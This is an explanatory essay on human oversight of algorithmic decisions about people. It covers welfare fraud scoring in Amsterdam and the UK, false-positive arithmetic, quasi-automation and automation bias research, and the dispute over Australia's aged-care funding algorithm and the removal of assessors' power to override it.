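# Blind trust in algorithmic decisions and the case for human correction

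## How an algorithm's output becomes a decision about a person

An algorithm is a fixed procedure, written by people or learned from data, that turns information about a case into an output, such as a score, flag, class or recommendation. Benefit offices use algorithms to pick out claims for checking, banks to rate borrowers, hospitals to mark suspicious scans, and police forces to estimate who will reoffend. Some are simple enough to work through on paper, while others are statistical models fitted to thousands of past cases.

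An algorithm's output affects nobody until a person or another piece of software acts on it. If an office sends everyone who scores above 0.5 to an investigator, a score of 0.6 leads to an investigation, but it would not if the limit were 0.7. A wrong output causes harm only after a series of steps, and at most of them somebody could in principle notice the mistake and correct it. Whether anybody does depends a good deal on how the organisation arranges those steps.

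### One welfare application, step by step

In 2023 Amsterdam tested an algorithm called Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications for welfare benefits. The city gave journalists the model, its documentation and aggregate test results, so outsiders know in unusual detail how an application was processed.

*Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, lists the data Amsterdam's model used: the applicant's address and housing situation from the population register, and earlier benefits, income and assets from the city's own files. The model turned 15 such data points into a risk score. An application that scored above 0.56 went forward for further investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of a journalists' review of the model.

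The city labelled these applications "investigation-worthy", but the label alone could not result in a refusal. An employee in the enforcement department first checked whether the application merited an investigation. If it did, a second employee investigated and gave an opinion, and a third, in the income support department, granted, rejected or dismissed the application. Applications without the label went straight to income support, where staff could still use their own judgement to refer them for investigation.

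An investigation burdens the applicant whatever its result. Investigators can request bank records, summon applicants to city hall and in some cases visit homes unannounced, and applicants may have to wait for payment in the meantime. Under the ordinary process, where caseworkers choose which applications to investigate, more than half of the investigations find no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, gave that figure in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

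Somebody then has to tell the applicant the decision. The Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity, studied this step in Universal Credit, the UK's digital benefit for people of working age. The charity's *You reap what you code* (2023) describes design choices that keep claimants from finding and understanding decisions: inconsistent notices, inadequate reasons and inaccurate statements of the right to appeal. Claimants also may not know that a score played a part. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes a European city where an automated system put hundreds of welfare recipients a year under investigation, and few of them realised that it had scored them. A claimant who does not know what happened has little to contest in the last step, the review of the result.

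### The choices behind a score

Smart Check assessed whether a welfare application was worth investigating, not whether the applicant was entitled to welfare. Its builders chose that target because the system could learn it from old records, in this case the outcomes of 3,400 past investigations. City employees had carried out those investigations, and the city admitted that the labelling left room for subjective interpretation. People also chose the input data. After objections from a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, the city reduced the number of variables and left out age.

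Someone also had to choose the threshold, and a lower one catches more faulty applications but flags more correct ones too. During the pilot, Smart Check led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low. Another choice is the default action, which is what happens when nobody steps in. With the same model and scores, Amsterdam could have rejected every flagged application outright, or paid every applicant immediately and checked afterwards.

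The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) hides an algorithm's risk scores from the staff who review requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants. As Counsel, a magazine for barristers, describes the process, a model trained on past fraudulent claims scores each claimant, and staff review those above a threshold. According to DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025), the staff do not learn that a model made the referral, and they receive control cases mixed in with the high-risk ones. A refused advance does not automatically end the claim for Universal Credit itself. Hiding the model's output presumably withholds information that might sometimes help the reviewer.

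### Automated decisions, decision support and where errors come from

An automated decision takes effect without a person judging the case, while in decision support a person makes the decision and the algorithm's output is one input. Amsterdam classified Smart Check as decision support and stated that there was no automated decision-making, since employees were involved between the label and the result. Even in decision support, though, part of the judging is done before the person starts. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a support system has already selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from them before anyone sees a recommendation.

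Either arrangement can run on rules or on a learned model. In a rule-based system, people write the steps, such as refusing an applicant whose savings exceed a limit. Hall, in a thesis on Universal Credit, defines an algorithmic system at its most basic as a finite number of steps followed to reach an outcome, which covers both this sort of rule and machine learning. In a learned system, people choose the data and the target, and software works out from old cases how much each item should count. A caseworker can usually check a written rule against the law, but a learned weight reflects only a pattern in past records, with no written rule to check. Some models, including Smart Check, do let staff see which items raised a score.

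Wrong outputs are of two kinds. A false positive is a flag on a case that should not have one, and a false negative is a missed case that should have had one. Both have several ordinary causes:

- Bad records: an outdated address or a mistyped income goes into the calculation like any correct entry.
- A proxy in place of the real question: in 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual adjusted pupils' grades by their schools' past results, and about 40% of pupils received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.
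- Changed conditions: more than half of the cases in Smart Check's training data carried the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers in practice flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.
- Faulty rules: Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and a mismatch often led straight to a debt notice.

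### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose an office receives 10,000 claims, of which 500 are ineligible. Its system flags 90% of the ineligible claims and mistakenly flags 5% of the eligible ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Eligible | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

The system correctly classifies 450 ineligible and 9,025 eligible claims, a total of 9,475, so the office can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 94.75%. Yet 475 of its 925 flags (51%) are wrong, so a flagged claimant is slightly more likely to be eligible than ineligible.

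The two figures differ because accuracy is measured over all the claims, while the share of flags that are wrong is measured only over the flagged ones. Most of the claims are eligible ones that the system correctly left alone. A system that never flagged anybody would be right about all 9,500 eligible claims and would score 95%, slightly more than the system in the example, without catching any ineligible claims. The share of flags that are wrong depends on three quantities: the proportion of claims that are ineligible (p), the proportion of ineligible claims that the system flags (s) and the proportion of eligible claims that it flags (f).

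Share of flags that are wrong = (1 − p) × f ÷ [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

With p at 0.05, s at 0.9 and f at 0.05, the share of flags that are mistakes is 0.0475 ÷ 0.0925, or 51%. If the system stays the same but half of the claims are ineligible, it flags 4,500 claims correctly and 250 wrongly, so just 5% of its flags are mistakes. Its accuracy drops to 92.5%, even though its flags are far more reliable.

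Amsterdam faced a gap of this kind when it moved from training data in which most cases were suspect to a stream of ordinary applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' figures for the city's first model, 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants and 33% of those on non-Dutch applicants were wrong. The share of wrong flags is likely to be larger wherever fewer applications merit investigation. The council of benefit recipients put the rate of fraudulent applications at about 3%. If 3% of the claims in the example were ineligible, 64% of the flags would be wrong.

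The system in the example is still useful for choosing which claims to check again. Checking the 925 flagged claims finds 450 ineligible ones, while checking 925 claims at random would find about 46. But if the office refused every flagged claim, it would be wrong more often than right. The 50 ineligible claims without a flag also go undetected unless somebody checks unflagged claims.

### In the loop, on the loop and over the loop

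People who design and regulate such systems describe the human as in, on or over the loop. A person in the loop approves each case before anything happens, so in the example an officer would sign each refusal. A person on the loop watches the system work and can intervene, so an officer might have ten days to stop a refusal letter that otherwise goes out automatically. A person over the loop sets the system's aims and limits and reviews the totals without handling single cases, so a manager would read a monthly report on refusals and appeals.

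Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find the spatial picture misleading and propose a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop if the process stops, and on the loop if it continues unless the person intervenes. By this test, a required approval and a right of veto differ in kind, although an older scale of automation lists them as neighbouring levels. Baum and Laux have no separate category for being over the loop. They treat periodic review and limits set in advance as forms of being on the loop, but unlike live monitoring, neither can change a decision that has already taken effect. A manager who learns from the monthly report that half the flags were wrong can raise the threshold, but claimants the office has already refused stay refused unless someone reopens their cases.

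One process can contain several of these positions. The Amsterdam employee who checked a labelled application was a gate, because an investigation required that employee's approval. For unlabelled applications the staff were a switch, because an investigation took place only if one of them asked for it. The same person can also hold two roles. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who overrides some of a diagnostic system's outputs and reports a pattern of errors to the people responsible for the system as a whole.

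### When support turns into automation

Requiring a person to act before a decision takes effect does not guarantee that they examine it. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people merely rubber-stamp an otherwise automated process. One of his cases is the border search, where an algorithm scores airline passengers from booking records and other data, and police officers decide whom to stop. Officers may in theory ignore a match, but Wagner thinks this very unlikely, partly because the police use each search to test and calibrate the system, and partly because officers have so little time. The EU's border agency put the average time for deciding whether a traveller is legitimate at 12 seconds. Wagner's evidence on the officers' conduct is thin, since it comes from conversations with people who know the field, but the mechanism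 is plausible, and the officer remains personally liable for a search that the algorithm in effect selected.

Wagner offers seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. Five are little time per case, low qualifications, heavy personal liability, poor support and a system to which the operator must adapt. The other two are that the operator lacks some of the relevant information, and that the operator lacks the authority to change the result or does not use it. Poland's profiling of job seekers between 2014 and 2019 met several of these criteria. Software sorted the unemployed into three categories of support and advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports excessive workloads, insufficient training and local managers who discouraged or even prohibited overrides. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, can keep operators from overriding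 a system even without pressure from managers.

The label "human in the loop" does not distinguish a person who checks an algorithm's output from one who merely approves it. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares loose use of the label to greenwashing, because the phrase suggests safety without any account of what the human does. The label can also bring a legal advantage, because European law places special safeguards on decisions based solely on automated processing. According to the EDPS, an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume that the system is running by itself and supervise it accordingly.

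Wagner's last criterion, frequent disagreement, needs care because reviewers who nearly always agree with a system may be careless, or the system may nearly always be right. A perfect reviewer would agree with 94.75% of all 10,000 outputs but with fewer than half of the 925 flags. Suppose the office's reviewers see only the flags and correctly override 20 of them. They agree with the system in 98% of cases, but their catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that they override, is 20 out of 475, or about 4%. The other 455 eligible claimants lose their benefit even though a person reviewed their cases.

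## Why an algorithm should be a tool and not the decision maker, and the case against

An office whose reviewers catch only 4% of the wrong flags could train the reviewers better or dismiss them and let every flag take effect. The choice depends partly on whether an algorithm should ever make the final decision about a person. On the tool view, the algorithm should only supply an output, and a person with the power to depart from it should make the decision. Lawyers and computer scientists have defended this view on several grounds. Their opponents, many of them psychologists and economists, can cite seventy years of evidence that experts who judge cases in their heads seldom do better than a simple formula.

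### A narrower question than the decision asks

A model can learn only a target that somebody has recorded. Amsterdam's Smart Check learned from old investigations, although the final decision was about entitlement to welfare. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues treat this mismatch as a general fault of systems that predict a person's future and base a decision on the prediction. They studied eight such systems closely and concluded that their criticisms applied to all of them. A prediction also doesn't determine what to do about it. Given the same score for a defendant who will probably miss a court date, a court could jail the defendant or send a reminder by text message.

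*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) measured racial bias in an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted what each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. This mismatch harmed Black patients, who had cost the health system less than equally ill white patients and so received lower scores. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

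The weakest step in the argument for the tool view is the claim that a person must correct for the gap between what the algorithm predicts and the question that needs answering. Obermeyer and colleagues reduced the bias by 84% without a human reviewer, by changing the algorithm to predict health as well as cost. People also rely on stand-ins. A caseworker who judges an applicant's honesty by his manner is answering an easier question than the one in front of her.

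### Circumstances that nobody foresaw

Binns, in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), bases the argument for human judgement on individual justice, the idea that an official should assess each case on its own merits without generalising from other cases. A written rule treats everyone who meets its conditions alike, and a learned model does the same with everyone whose recorded data are identical, however many items it uses. If a relevant fact is not among the inputs, it cannot change the output.

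Suppose a rule stops a benefit after two missed appointments, and a claimant missed both because she was in a coma. The office can add a field for hospital stays, but the next claimant may have missed hers because a flood cut off her village. An official who hears either explanation can see that it matters, even though nobody listed it in advance.

Schauer had already questioned the premise in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), arguing that seemingly individual judgements also rest on generalisations. The official who excuses the woman in a coma relies on a belief about what people in comas can do. Binns's point also fits a system with fixed inputs better than it fits a language model, which can take in the claimant's own account, though nobody can be sure beforehand how the model will weigh it. But the argument is weakest in practice, because an official who may make exceptions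 has to recognise which cases are exceptional, and can easily treat ordinary cases as exceptions too. Two claimants with the same story may then get different answers from different officials.

### Reasons and a chance to object

*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the American law professor Citron, opens with failures of ordinary rule-based software. Between 2004 and 2007, programmers who translated Colorado's benefit rules into code got more than 900 of them wrong, which led to hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions. The programmers had in effect changed the state's policy without telling the public, and claimants who asked why their benefits had stopped could not get a useful explanation.

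Citron's argument starts from constitutional law. Before an American government agency takes away a benefit, it generally owes the person notice and an opportunity to be heard. Neither protects the person much if the agency cannot reconstruct which rules its software applied. Citron wanted agencies to keep audit trails, and hearing officers to explain in detail how far they had relied on a computer's output. She also wanted agencies not to automate decisions that call for discretion.

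Most of these demands concern records and hearings, and an agency could meet them after an automated first decision. A program that applies written rules could print the rule that decided the case, which many caseworkers don't provide. Citron's argument therefore supports review on request more strongly than it supports a human decision in every case.

### Authority given to an accountable person

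A statute usually names the person who may decide, such as a minister, a judge or an official with delegated powers. If that person merely passes on an algorithm's output, arguably nobody with authority has made the decision, and nobody can properly answer for the result.

An Australian court took a similar view in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A tax official had entered details into a template, and a computer generated a letter that appeared to release a taxpayer from interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum. Most of the judges held that the tax office had not decided to release him, because a decision required somebody to reach a conclusion by a mental process and no official had done so. The taxpayer lost, so requiring a human mind does not always protect the citizen.

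The argument also depends on what the legislature has chosen. A legislature that gave a power to an official can give it to a computer program instead, or keep the official and approve rules that permit only one answer. Anyone who objects to such a law has to use one of the other arguments.

### Seventy years of comparisons

Meehl, an American psychologist, framed the opposing case in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared clinical prediction, in which an expert combines the facts of a case in his or her head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula combines them. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies comparing the two, depending on how strictly one counts. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

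By the time Dawes, Faust and Meehl wrote *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), there were nearly 100 comparisons with much the same result. In one of them, clinicians tried to tell neurotic from psychotic patients by their scores on a personality questionnaire. The competing formula added three of the scores, subtracted two others and compared the total with a cutoff. It classified 70% of the patients correctly, while the clinicians averaged 62% and the best of them reached 67%.

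Formulas have a real but often modest advantage over human judgement. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. For an office with thousands of cases, however, equal accuracy is enough to favour the formula, because it costs less.

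Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought that formulas predicted better than clinicians largely because a formula gives the same answer for the same data and weights each item by how well it has predicted the outcome. People do neither reliably, and clinicians seldom find out how their predictions turned out. Meehl allowed for exceptions. A formula may predict from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. In practice, people who are allowed to override a formula tend to find too many such exceptions.

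Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein have a name, *noise*, for unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. In their book *Noise* (2021) they describe a test at an insurance company, where executives expected two underwriters who priced the same risk to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%. They also recount a study in which 208 American federal judges considered 16 hypothetical cases, and agreed unanimously on a prison term in only three. Bias, by contrast, is the average error in one direction. The two combine as follows:

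Mean squared error = bias² + noise²

By this measure, reducing noise helps as much as reducing squared bias by the same amount. A fixed algorithm has no noise of this kind, since it returns the same output for the same inputs on any day and in any office.

### Judges against a model

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues extended the comparison to a higher-stakes decision. After an arrest, a New York judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. State law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers had records of 758,027 such cases from 2008 to 2013 and trained a model to predict that risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

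The researchers could not just compare the model's choices with the judges', since nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge might have jailed someone for a good reason that the records omit, such as the defendant's behaviour in the courtroom. But courts assign similar defendants to lenient and strict judges, so the researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and used the model to choose the riskiest for jail, until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. Because all these defendants had been released, the records showed how each had behaved.

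In the study's policy simulations, the model could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more missed dates. The judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to return to court. The simulated reductions assume that the model replaces the judge. A court that only showed judges the score would see smaller reductions if they ignored it in the wrong cases.

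### Huq on a right to a human decision

A person might have a right to a human decision even where humans judge worse. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq, another American law professor, considers four possible grounds for such a right. Accuracy across the population does not support it, since machines are sometimes more accurate. Taking part in a decision and hearing the reasons for it are valuable, but an agency can provide for both when a machine decides, and many human decisions include neither. Officials sort people into classes just as machines do, so the complaint that machines fail to treat people as individuals applies to officials too. Finally, some automated systems harm society, which is a reason to restrict those systems but does not establish a right against all of them.

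Huq concludes that none of this supports a general right and instead proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Roughly, the state would have to show that its system is accurate and fair enough for how it is used. The proposal allows human review where it improves the results. Its weakness is that someone has to measure the system's errors, and agencies often start using systems before anyone has done this.

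### Predicting and deciding

Meehl and Kleinberg measured who predicts better, while Binns and Citron ask who should decide and what that person owes to the people affected. A decision usually needs a prediction, but it also needs a view on how bad each kind of error is, and somebody with the authority to act on that view. In Kleinberg's study, the same ranking of defendants can be used to reduce either missed court dates or the number of people in jail, and the model provides no basis for choosing between them. Kleinberg and colleagues also warn against judging a decision maker by the single outcome that a model predicts when the decision maker may have had other aims.

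One can therefore accept all of Meehl's evidence and still want a person to decide. That person would let the formula make the prediction, choose the threshold openly, and override the result only for a decisive fact the formula leaves out, such as a broken leg. Someone who thinks people deserve reasons could also prefer an automated first decision backed by a proper review.

Evidence about prediction comes closest to settling whether an algorithm should decide when the decision is little more than a prediction that can be checked later. Bail decisions fit that description fairly well. The amount of help a frail person needs at home is much harder to check, because nobody sees afterwards which level of funding would have been right.

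### Eight levels of home care

In Australia, an algorithm makes the final decision on an older person's funding level under Support at Home, a programme that began on 1 November 2025. The programme subsidises cleaning, meals, gardening and other help so that older people can stay out of residential care. It has eight levels of ongoing funding, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A result one level too low can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

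An assessor interviews the applicant, for up to three hours if the case is complex, and enters the answers in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool. It includes 11 clinically validated instruments, such as tests of mobility and cognition, which the assessor uses as needed. An algorithm then processes the answers in three layers, which officials describe in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers released on request:

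- The person's functional abilities.
- How well existing help already meets the person's needs.
- "Compounding factors" that make the case more complex than others with similar abilities and support.

The first two layers are written as criteria in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025. The third consists of regression equations, statistical formulas that combine several items into one number, which the Rules omit. The algorithm can assign a person to one of the eight levels, direct them to a separate home support programme, or classify them as ineligible for ongoing help. The assessor cannot change the result. *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*, in The Medical Republic, reports that the department objects to calling this system "AI".

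A second algorithm sets the applicant's priority, which determines how long they wait for funding. Assessors can also write free-text notes, which help them draw up a support plan later. Officials confirmed at a Senate hearing, covered in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, that the notes do not affect the funding level. Binns's objection applies almost word for word, since two people with the same coded answers get the same level whatever the assessor has written about them.

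### How assessors lost the override

In a small 2022 trial, with actors playing the older people, assessors could override the algorithm. According to HelloCare (2025), guidance from May 2025 still allowed assessors to accept or adjust its results and encouraged them to add their own recommendations. However, officials told the Senate that the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, about a year before that guidance, to remove the override.

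The department issued a revised manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began. In talking points for calls to assessment organisations, officials gave the example of a level 5 result, which the assessor must accept. Assessors may use the override only to recommend short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, or a place in residential care. The officials also prepared an answer saying that assessors could not override the result for First Nations people. The software still had an override button, so the department planned to monitor who pressed it.

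An assessment delegate, who has the legal power to approve care, still makes the formal decision but must follow the method in the Rules. David Pocock, an independent senator, asked what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, a senior official, called the delegate "a point of check and balance" who makes sure the assessor has filled in the tool properly. She said the assessor's own decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers describe the person accurately.

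This work is useful because a wrong answer about mobility can change the level, but it is not human review, because the delegate cannot change a result they find unsuitable. The argument from accountable authority does little to help the delegate. Australian law still names a person as the decision maker, but the government has written rules that allow that person only one answer.

### The government's case for consistency

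Greg Pugh, who heads the department's home support division, told the senators that the old system had failed because it relied so much on discretion. People with similar needs had received very different packages depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 about 20% to 25% of packages were at level four, the old system's highest, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. He also blamed the old system for A$4 billion in unspent funds, which he attributed partly to people receiving more than they needed.

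The difference between jurisdictions is probably too large for local variation in age and health to explain fully. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people may leave a package unspent when no local provider has staff. Still, the variation is the kind of noise that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe. An algorithm with fixed rules removes differences between assessors who record the same answers, but assessors may still record different answers about the same person, especially as they conduct about 24% of assessments by telephone.

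Removing noise does not remove bias. Suppose a woman needs level 5. If half of all assessors would give her level 4 and the other half level 6, their bias is zero, their noise is one level, and their mean squared error is 1. An algorithm that always gives her level 4 has no noise, a bias of one level, and the same mean squared error. Under the algorithm, everyone in her position gets too little care. The critique in the Hindustan Times suggests that the algorithm may fund people at lower levels than experts would, but it gives no figures.

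To reassure doubters, officials point out that the algorithm draws on more than 22,000 assessments from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. Taylor Fry, a consultancy, reviewed the data for the department. It mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. Its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to replace a human decision maker. The firm also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without direct consequences for funding. It found several gaps in the data, including that assessors had hardly used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

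Unlike Meehl's comparisons, the Australian case has no outcome against which to score both the formula and the experts. According to the Hindustan Times critique, experts estimated how much support people with given answers would need, and no public study has tested whether funding at the resulting levels gives good results. A formula built on experts' estimates may well be more consistent than the experts, but it will repeat any mistake they share. The critique also claims that the error rates of the 11 instruments compound when combined, but independent errors can partly cancel out. Only a test against outcomes would show which happens here.

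Sam Rae, the aged care minister, answers that the algorithm does not replace assessors because it relies on what they enter (The Weekly SOURCE, 2026). He is right about errors that begin with a wrong or missing entry. But better data entry cannot help if the entries are correct and the level the algorithm assigns is unsuitable. The department has still tended to attribute wrong results to the assessors, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*.

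### Review requests and the override bill

An applicant who disagrees with a classification has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. By the time of the Senate hearing, the department had registered about 800 requests for review. It had finished 181 and changed the decision in 24 of them (13%).

That figure is a poor guide to the algorithm's error rate. People who ask for a review have more reason than most to suspect a mistake, which raises the figure. But officials read the Rules as forbidding anyone to approve an ongoing level other than the algorithm's. If reviewers must follow the same reading, they can correct a wrong entry but not an unsuitable result that follows from correct entries, which lowers the figure. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that requests later rose nearly sixfold. The rise is good evidence of dissatisfaction but little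 evidence of how often the algorithm is wrong.

Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had been turned into a prescriptive algorithm. In its *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026), the Inspector-General of Aged Care, the sector's watchdog, listed flaws in the tool, long waits and rising prices among the features of the programme that too often speed up people's decline.

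In June 2026 Mark Butler, the health minister, announced a three-month review of the tool, but *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (Egan, 2026) found that it did not cover human oversight. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, responded with the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026, which would restore qualified assessors' power to override the tool, according to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026). The Senate passed the bill by early July, with the governing Labor party voting against it. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Rae then promised that the government would create its own oversight mechanism.

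The department made it easier to correct an assessment after completion. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes how staff can amend the answers and run the algorithm again, which may produce a different level. The delegate sees both the original and new results. This matters because an assessor who is sure the level is wrong but is not allowed to override it has a motive to adjust the answers until the algorithm gives a better one. An open override with a written reason would be easier to audit. HelloCare (2026) credits the June changes with helping people in absurd situations, but points out that the algorithm still decides.

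In July the government began letting assessors refer to the department any results they consider wrong. It published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October and announced a strengthened review of certain decisions ten days later. A review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027. These measures all move the judgement from the assessor who met the applicant to an official who did not. This may keep exceptions consistent, but it takes time that a frail applicant may not have.

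### The Ombudsman's report of October 2026

Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found in a report of 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate, and the public had no adequate explanation of how answers led to results. The department had also not fulfilled two recommendations from the Robodebt inquiry, as EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports.

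Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) makes the same point and adds that he called for an independent clinical evaluation. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* could mislead readers on this point because it describes many of the outcomes as inappropriate. That description presumably rests on complaints and individual cases. One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Such a case is a good reason to examine the priority algorithm, but it does not show how many similar cases there are.

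His findings therefore bear on who should decide, and on what terms, but don't settle who predicts better. They are strongest on the issues Citron raises. Anderson said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, an official had written to colleagues that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was *not* a black box model. Both were right in a way, because the official could read the equations, but an applicant who looked up the Rules would not have found the third layer there. Anderson welcomed the publication of 6 October, but thought it unclear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result.

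Anderson also weakened the government's two main replies. The department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm, but he answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The government also replied that assessors supply the inputs. That assumes the assessors are competent, yet the department had not checked whether all of them held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. Huq's alternative to a human decision, a machine decision of demonstrated quality, is therefore not yet available to these applicants.

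The central one of Anderson's ten recommendations is to change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Clinical inappropriateness is close to Meehl's broken leg, if the delegate has to name the fact that the algorithm missed. The best-interests test is much wider. Almost anyone who needs help at home would benefit from more of it, so a conscientious delegate could invoke the test in most cases, and the old differences between regions might return. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to its narrower July pathway for complex cases, which Anderson doubted was enough.

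A Senate committee that examined the programme reached a similar view in an interim report. Its 19 recommendations included an immediate change in the law to allow a human override at the point of assessment, according to the summary in Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The senators went further than Anderson and argued that the two algorithms frequently underestimate need, but the summary cites no measured error rate.

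The government has commissioned an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms, with a report due in the first half of 2027. To compare the algorithm with assessors, the reviewers would need to record both judgements for a sample of applicants and then follow how those people fared on the funding they received.

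## Why people accept wrong outputs

The override that Anderson recommends would help an older person only if a delegate noticed that the funding level was wrong and was willing to change it. In experiments, people who are free to correct a computer often fail to correct its mistakes, even when the evidence is on the screen. This tendency, called automation bias, also includes missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Published rates of automation bias run from under 4% of trials to around 80% of wrong outputs, and much of that gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

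### Following wrong advice and missing what nobody flagged

An error of commission is acting on a wrong output. In the earlier example of the benefit office, an officer makes one by refusing any of the 475 eligible claimants the system wrongly flagged. An error of omission is overlooking something because the system did not flag it. The officer makes one by paying one of the 50 ineligible claims that the system did not flag, even though a bank statement in the file shows undeclared savings. He has to doubt a result to avoid the first error, and search a file unprompted to avoid the second.

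The psychologists Mosier and Skitka described both errors in the 1990s, when computers were taking over much of the work in airliner cockpits. In *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids* (1996), they argued that people use an automated cue as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing information. They and their colleagues later gave professional pilots a false engine-fire warning in a flight simulator. The pilots shut down the engine even though the other instruments showed no fire, and many afterwards remembered confirming signs that had never appeared.

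*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who monitored simulated flight instruments with and without a computer aid. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it noticed 97%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though fully reliable gauges contradicted it.

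Recent experiments mostly test errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong output, because researchers can easily show someone a wrong score and see whether they follow it. They know much less about errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. These errors matter at least as much where staff examine only the flagged cases.

### How a reviewer comes to accept a mistake

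In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both kinds of error to where people direct their attention. Someone with several tasks pays less attention to the one a machine handles well. Because the machine is usually right, skipping a check seldom has consequences, so the person gradually checks less. Some people look at an instrument that contradicts the machine without registering what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey found this pattern in experts as well as beginners and thought that practice alone would not remove it.

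Improving a system may make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Checking less when mistakes are rare is a sensible use of limited time, but it harms the claimants whose cases the system gets wrong.

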